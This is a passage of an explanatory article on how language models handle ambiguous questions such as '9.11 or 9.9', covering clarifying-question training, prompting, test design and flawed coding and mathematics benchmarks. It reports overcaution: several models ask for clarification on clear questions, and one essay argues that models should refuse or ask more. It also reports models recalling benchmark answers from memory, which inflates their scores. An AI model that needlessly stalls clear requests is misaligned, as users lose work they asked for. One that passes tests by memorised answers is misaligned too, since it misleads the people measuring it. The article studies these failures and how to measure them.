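CircleClar beat the alternatives in seven of twelve comparisons at recovering the set of answers a model could give. Its advantage shrank with stronger models. On a carefully checked set of 100 questions, it scored 68.9 with GPT-5.5, while asking GPT-5.5 once for all plausible answers scored 68.5. The extra work is hard to justify for a strong model, especially when the user only wanted a one-word answer.

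Holter and colleagues use a similar trigger for subjective descriptions such as "originality". Their system, AttriFy, estimates how many interpretations a description allows and, based on that estimate, either asks the user about the description or writes a program that applies it.

### Prompting instead of training

Telling a model to ask takes much less work than training it to, and several of these papers tested how well it works. Gu and colleagues told their models to check for missing information before solving a problem. DeepSeek's model then declined 52.7% of unanswerable questions, up from 18.6%, and Qwen's declined 65.8%, up from 21.1%. With Judge-Then-Solve training, the rates were 88.5% and 72.4%, so the prompt alone gave Qwen's model most of the benefit. Both models were also more accurate on clear questions with the prompt than with Judge-Then-Solve.

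The results for Abstain-R1 are similar. Five examples in the prompt raised the untrained three-billion-parameter model's rate of correct explanations from 0.6% to 44.4%, while training raised it to 55.1%. With the same examples, the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reached 60.1% and wrongly declined fewer answerable questions than the trained small model. Training worked better than prompting for the small model, but a developer who could run the larger model might have done as well with a prompt.

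Prompts seem to work less well when the hard part is telling real ambiguity from apparent ambiguity. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) describes models with three billion parameters trained only to make this distinction and write the clarifying question. The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A small model like this can check a user's message before a larger one answers it.

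Their 3,509 training examples included *hard negatives*, which look ambiguous but aren't. For instance, a user says "I work in the Northeast division" and later asks when the services of "this division" are available. "This division" is unclear on its own, but the user's earlier message shows which one they mean.

He and colleagues compared their model with seven prompted models, which all received the same written rules about when to ask:

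| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | Clear questions that look ambiguous | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, prompted | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | 73.1% |

The figures show how often each model made the right choice. GPT-4o missed about half of the ambiguous questions. GPT-5.6 Sol caught nearly all of them but asked far too often, treating more than a quarter of the clear questions as ambiguous and more than half of those that only looked ambiguous. When He and colleagues removed the hard negatives from training, accuracy on borderline cases fell sharply.

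The fine-tuned model also wrote more complete questions. When it correctly detected ambiguity, it listed 85.7% of the options the user might have meant, compared with 73.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, the fine-tuned model had an advantage because its training and test examples came from the same process. Two of the researchers independently labelled 20 of the hard negatives and agreed on only 80% of them. A model that scores 96.2% on such cases has probably learned some of the dataset's conventions as well as what ambiguity is. Another of their fine-tuned models, Granite-4.0-micro, still outperformed prompted models in two new subject areas, banking and telecommunications, but the ambiguity there may have been much the same kind. Most of it was about which of several things a user meant, such as which credit card, rather than how to read a numeral.

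Training a model on questions like the one about 9.11 and 9.9 would require a different sort of hard negative. "Which is bigger, 9.95 or 9.9?" has the same answer under both readings. "Which is heavier, 9.11 kg or 9.9 kg?" can only be about decimals. A question about 3.11 and 3.9 that follows a request to install the later Python release can only be about versions. Without examples like these, a model could learn to ask a clarifying question whenever a prompt contains two numerals with dots in them.

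## Ambiguity in tests of what models can do

A single wrong answer to "Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?" is weak evidence about what a model can do. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so one wrong answer in one run is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any failure rate above 2.5%. Ten wrong answers in ten runs would raise that minimum to 69%, but only for the same question in the same format. Sandoval's results suggest that changing the format can reverse the answer.

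A model that fails under one prompt may still be able to do the task. To distinguish failure from inability, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran each task ten times in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. Besides a model's average score, they reported its *aptitude*, the 90th percentile of its scores, and its *unreliability*, the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. A model that solves a hard programming problem in half its runs has high aptitude and high unreliability. These measures work less well for 9.11 and 9.9, because a model that guesses between two numerals will also be right about half the time, so a tester needs many different pairs to rule out guessing.

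The bare question also tests two things at once: whether a model can compare numbers, and whether it guesses what the user means. Take a pair on which the decimal and component readings disagree. Let q be the probability that the model adopts the decimal reading, a its accuracy at comparing decimals, and b its accuracy at comparing components. Then

P(decimal answer) = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b).

The last term covers cases where a model adopts the component reading but makes a mistake and happens to give the decimal answer. A model that always adopts the decimal reading but compares decimals correctly only 60% of the time scores 0.6. So does a model that compares perfectly under both readings but adopts the decimal one only 60% of the time. The first model would score higher if it compared decimals more accurately, and the second would score higher if the question made clear that the numbers are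 decimals.

### Keeping ambiguity out

A test of arithmetic should state the intended reading, either in words ("Which decimal number is bigger?") or with a unit ("Which is heavier, 9.11 kg or 9.9 kg?"). But the wording can also give too much away. Writing 9.9 as 9.90, for example, lets a model answer correctly even if it uses the faulty whole-number rule, because 90 is greater than 11. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), a paper on coding tests, calls such giveaways *spoilers* and recommends telling the model what the task requires without doing part of the work for it.

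The numbers need to vary too. If every pair resembles 9.11 and 9.9, a model can get full marks by always choosing the shorter numeral, as some children do. Testers can detect this by including pairs such as 9.95 and 9.9, where the longer numeral is larger. They can also ask about each pair in both orders, so that a model that always picks the second numeral will be right only half the time. Testers should also use several prompt formats and report the score for each, because an average can hide a format in which the model nearly always fails.

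The pair 9.11 and 9.9 is now a poor choice for a test, because a model may have memorised the answer. A tester could still include the pair to check for memorisation. If a model gets it right but fails on most similar pairs, such as 7.13 and 7.8, it has probably memorised that answer without learning how to compare decimals.

A tester could separate the effects of training and format by giving a base model and its fine-tuned version the same plain text, then giving the fine-tuned model the same questions in its chat template. The plain text would begin with a few worked examples to keep the base model on task. These examples should state which reading of the question is intended and vary the position of the right answer.

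### Unclear tasks in coding tests

Ambiguity also affects tests of much harder skills. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task describes a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI tried to exclude unclear tasks by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates.

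In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it no longer reported scores on the set. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a detail that the description leaves open | 35.5% | The tests need a function named "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name |
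| The tests check for extra features | 18.8% | The description covers one fault, but the tests cover three |
| Other problems | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model had trouble with. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. This share is still well above the earlier estimate of 5% to 10% in *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If no model could solve those 82 tasks fairly, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so some of the apparent slowdown in progress may have come from flaws in the test.

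GPT-5.2 still solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks and solutions from memory. Unclear tasks can therefore make scores too low, when the tests reject good solutions, or too high, when models have already seen the answer.

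OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final judgment, counted 200 broken tasks, while human engineers counted 249. Some broken tasks reject correct solutions, and others have tests so lax that incomplete solutions pass. Leading models had reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if every broken task rejected correct solutions.

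The agents in this review could search each project's code. This helped them separate reasonable ambiguity, which a programmer could resolve by looking at nearby code, from requirements that nobody could infer. The same distinction applies to 9.11 and 9.9. If a tester asks which is bigger within a list of Debian releases, the question is fair because the context makes it clear that these are version numbers.

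Some coding tasks have two sensible readings even in context. *TestJack* (2026) reports that 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, have underspecified prompts. In two of these tasks, the reference solution follows one sensible reading. For both tasks, every model solution the researchers audited passed the official tests but failed an extra test that required this reading. Adding that test to the benchmark would have penalised models for choosing the other reading.

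Test makers can fix a task by adding the missing details, but they have to decide how many to add. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* compared several kinds of hint on 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 69.5% of the tasks with the narrowest hints, which gave only the names that the code and the hidden tests had to share, an average of 1.2 per task. With 4.8 to 17.2 names per task, it solved 70.2% to 72.5%. That is at most four more tasks, with only one run per task, so the extra names made little difference. Longer hints can also contain spoilers. For one task, the fullest hint was 13 times as long as the basic one and named the command to run.

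### Badly posed mathematics problems

Mathematics problems can be unclear even after experts have checked them. In Igor Rivin's *Frontier LLMs Refuse Too Little, or RLHF Considered Harmful* (2026), a model checked close to 200 problems from a commercial benchmark of research mathematics and flagged more than half as not well posed, although mathematicians had written and reviewed them. About a third of the flagged problems lacked something essential, such as the definition of a symbol, and half left open a convention or parameter that mattered. The rest had cosmetic errors or were deliberately vague.

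If these figures are right, at least about a sixth of the problems had no answer as written. But Rivin doesn't name the benchmark or report how often the checker flags problems that are fine. False alarms are a risk, as Su and Cardie found with GPT-4o. Rivin also uses the essay to promote Polya, his tool for checking problems in this way. He calls the numbers incomplete and promises a preprint within a few weeks, but none seems to have appeared.

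The count also depends on how strict the checker is. One of Rivin's examples is a question about the equation dY/dz = AY, followed by "where" and a large matrix. The question writer evidently forgot to put "A =" before the matrix. Rivin thinks a careful reader should stop and ask, although he accepts that the matrix is very probably A. As with the bare question about 9.11 and 9.9, a model would usually do better to state that assumption and solve the problem.

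*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a much lower rate of serious problems. For this benchmark, 49 mathematicians contributed research questions. A review by language models and a comparison with model-written solutions then led to three questions being removed and several corrected. The final benchmark has 100 questions. The two collections may differ in quality, but the counts also measure different things. Rivin counted everything a model flagged, while the Leipzig figures cover only the changes that resulted from the review.

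Test makers can also include flawed problems on purpose. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*, the SOOHAK benchmark has 340 difficult problems and a separate set of 99 that contain contradictions or have no clear answer. Because the sets are separate, strong results on the difficult problems can't offset a model's failure to notice flaws.

### Asking the same question in three versions

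To find out whether ambiguity causes a model's wrong answers, a tester can ask about each pair of numerals in three ways: with no context, with "as decimals" added, and with "as software versions" added. Suppose a test has 200 pairs in which both numerals have the same whole-number part. The decimal and software-version readings give the same answer for 110 pairs, such as 9.95 and 9.9, and different answers for 90, such as 9.11 and 9.9. The score for the questions without context is the share of answers that are right under the decimal reading.

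Here are invented results for two models, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Bare | "As decimals" | "As software versions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (53.1–66.5) | 98% (95.0–99.2) | 97% (93.6–98.6) |
| B | 55% (48.1–61.7) | 57% (50.1–63.7) | 99% (96.4–99.7) |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the score, n is 200 and z is 1.96. The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) would give Model B's score of 99% an upper limit above 100%.

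Model A seems to misinterpret the question. It compares the numerals almost perfectly once the user says whether they are decimals or software versions, so a clarifying question would help it. Model B's scores suggest that it compares decimals poorly. It handles software versions well, but telling it that the numerals are decimals makes almost no difference, so a clarifying question wouldn't help.

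The bare scores alone can't separate the models, because their intervals overlap. The effect of adding "as decimals" can. Both versions use the same pairs, so the tester can count how many answers changed. If u pairs went from wrong to right and v went from right to wrong, the score changed by (u − v)/n, with a 95% interval of roughly

± 1.96 √(u + v − (u − v)²/n) / n.

Suppose u is 78 and v is 2 for Model A. Its score then rose by 38 percentage points, with an interval of 31 to 45. If u is 5 and v is 1 for Model B, its score rose by 2 points, with an interval of about −0.4 to 4.4, which includes zero.

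Separate scores for each kind of pair are more informative than the overall score. Model B's 57% on decimals is 114 right answers. If it got all 110 agreeing pairs right but only 4 of the 90 conflicting ones, it was nearly always comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers. If it got 63 agreeing pairs and 51 conflicting ones right, it was probably guessing. Transluce's starting score of 55% is hard to interpret for the same reason.

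The breakdown also makes it possible to estimate how often Model A adopted the decimal reading. Suppose that all its mistakes were on conflicting pairs. It then gave the decimal answer on 10 of the 90 pairs in the bare version. It was right on 86 as decimals and 84 as versions. With a = 86/90 and b = 84/90, the earlier formula becomes

10/90 = q × 86/90 + (1 − q) × 6/90,

which gives q = 0.05. Model A adopted the decimal reading only about 5% of the time. Its bare score of 60% hides this because the readings agree on more than half of the pairs.

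The added words might help Model A for another reason, such as by weakening an association with dates. A tester can check this by adding words that don't specify which meaning is intended, such as "Compare these two numerals". If those words also raised the score to 98%, ambiguity would be an unlikely explanation for the original lower score.

### Scoring replies to ambiguous questions

A test of how models handle ambiguity needs an answer key that lists every reading and its answer. The grader should also record whether the model asked a question separately from whether its answer was right:

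| Reply to the bare question | Did it ask? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9. | No | Right as decimals |
| 9.11. | No | Right as versions, but perhaps a mistake about decimals |
| As decimals, 9.11 is bigger. | No | Wrong |
| 9.9 as decimals, 9.11 as versions. | No | Right under both readings |
| Do you mean decimals or versions? | Yes | Grade it after the user replies |

A model can also answer and ask in the same reply, as in "9.9, if you mean decimals. Do you?" Su and Cardie counted such replies as both answering and asking. The required format matters too. Rivin found that models declined to answer less often when they had to fill in a set of fields, even though the final-answer field accepted any text. He gives no figures, but a test that requires a numeral is clearly a poor way to measure how often models ask clarifying questions.

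A test needs clear questions as controls, to detect models that ask for clarification too often. Suppose that half of a test's questions are ambiguous and a model asks for clarification every time. It catches all the ambiguous questions, and half of its requests are justified, so its F1 is 0.67, which looks respectable even though the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart. In one of its tests, *When and What to Ask* (2026) instead reports how often a model asks about vague tasks and, separately, how often it answers clear ones directly. The model that always asks would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. For decimals, the hard negatives suggested for training, such as 9.95 and 9.9, would also make good controls.

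Tests should score the clarifying question separately. Yang and colleagues measured whether it addressed the right missing detail and how close its meaning was to that of a reference question. The second measure can be misleading, because "Are these decimals?" and "Are these version numbers?" differ in meaning, but either would usually resolve the ambiguity. *When and What to Ask* also measures whether the model has obtained all the missing details before answering, and whether it keeps asking after it has them.

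Testing whether clarifying questions help requires a simulated user that is given the intended reading and reveals it only when asked, without giving away the answer. For the 9.11 question, the simulated user could reply "decimals" but not "the one ending in 9".

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models with a simulated user that revealed each task piece by piece. The models averaged 90% when they received the whole task at once and 65% when it came in pieces. They often guessed the missing details, answered too early and then relied on their mistakes. To check that rewording the task hadn't caused the drop, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message. They read several hundred conversations and found errors by the simulated user or the grading software in fewer than 5%. However, the simulated user could reveal the next piece whether or not the model asked for it, so the experiment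 doesn't measure how much asking helps.

For 9.11 and 9.9, the version of the question that specifies "as decimals" can serve as a control. If a model is right 98% of the time on that version but only 80% of the time after asking a clarifying question and being told "decimals", it has trouble using the reply.

### CLAMBER, QuestBench and Ambig-SWE

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) and *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) are three of the best-known tests in this area, and they measure different abilities.

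| Test | Material | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CLAMBER | About 12,000 clear and ambiguous requests | Whether a model detects ambiguity and writes a useful question |
| QuestBench | Logic, planning and maths problems, most with one missing fact | Whether a model can pick the right question from a list |
| Ambig-SWE | 500 coding tasks, with and without important details | Whether a model asks when it needs to, and whether asking improves its code |

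CLAMBER is the test closest to the 9.11 question, because one of its eight categories covers terms with several meanings. For example, "source of Nile" could mean where the river begins or a board game. Other categories are less similar to the 9.11 question. They include underspecified requests, such as "Suggest me some gifts for my mother", and requests about things the researchers made up.

The best model in the 2024 tests, GPT-3.5, detected ambiguity correctly 54% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. People found its clarifying questions helpful about half the time. Newer models did only somewhat better in Yang and colleagues' 2026 tests. One version of CLAMBER's prompt, which *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reproduces, tells the model to either answer or ask a clarifying question. The test therefore measures whether a model can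 choose between the two when prompted, which is easier than thinking to ask unprompted. Ta and colleagues also criticise CLAMBER and similar tests for focusing on whether the model detects ambiguity and writes a plausible question, instead of evaluating the whole conversation.

QuestBench deliberately covers underspecification instead of ambiguity, so it leaves out questions like the one about 9.11 and 9.9. In an example from Li and colleagues, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many are left. It should ask how many she had to begin with. For planning problems that already include all the necessary facts, the correct choice is "No questions needed".

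OpenAI's o1-preview chose the correct variable to ask about on 91.3% of the maths word problems, but on only 49.9% of the logic problems and 42.3% of the planning problems. The maths problems were easier partly because they had fewer variables to choose from, an average of 3.5 compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning.

To check whether models chose badly because they couldn't solve the problems at all, Li and colleagues also scored each model on only the problems it could solve once it had the missing fact. This hardly changed the logic scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with written-out reasoning, for example, went from 36.8% to 37.0%. Being able to solve a logic problem was not enough to work out what was missing from it. A newer test, *MIRA-Math* (2026), makes the task more realistic by having models write their own requests for missing information instead of choosing from a list.

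For Ambig-SWE, GPT-4o shortened the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out important details. It also played a user who had the full description and could answer questions about it. Models received either the full or the shortened description, along with more or less encouragement to ask:

| Model and instruction | Asked about a full description | Didn't ask about a shortened one |
|---|---|---|
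| Claude Sonnet 4, told it could ask | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking was critical | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to check for missing details | 95% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, under any instruction | 0% | 100% |

Llama asked about nearly everything, which shows why clear controls matter. In a separate experiment where the prompt required it to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many tasks from shortened descriptions as from full ones, so it could make good use of the replies.

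Vijayvargiya and colleagues built Ambig-SWE from SWE-bench Verified. They assumed that the original task descriptions were complete and treated any question about them as unnecessary. OpenAI's later audit found flaws in at least 82 of the 500 tasks, often because the description left out something that the hidden tests required. Some of the questions treated as unnecessary may therefore have been good ones.

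Models from 2026 still have trouble using clarifying questions to improve their answers. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tested models on ambiguous research tasks that required several searches. Encouraging ten of them to ask for clarification raised their average F1 for detecting ambiguity from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of tasks they got right rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.
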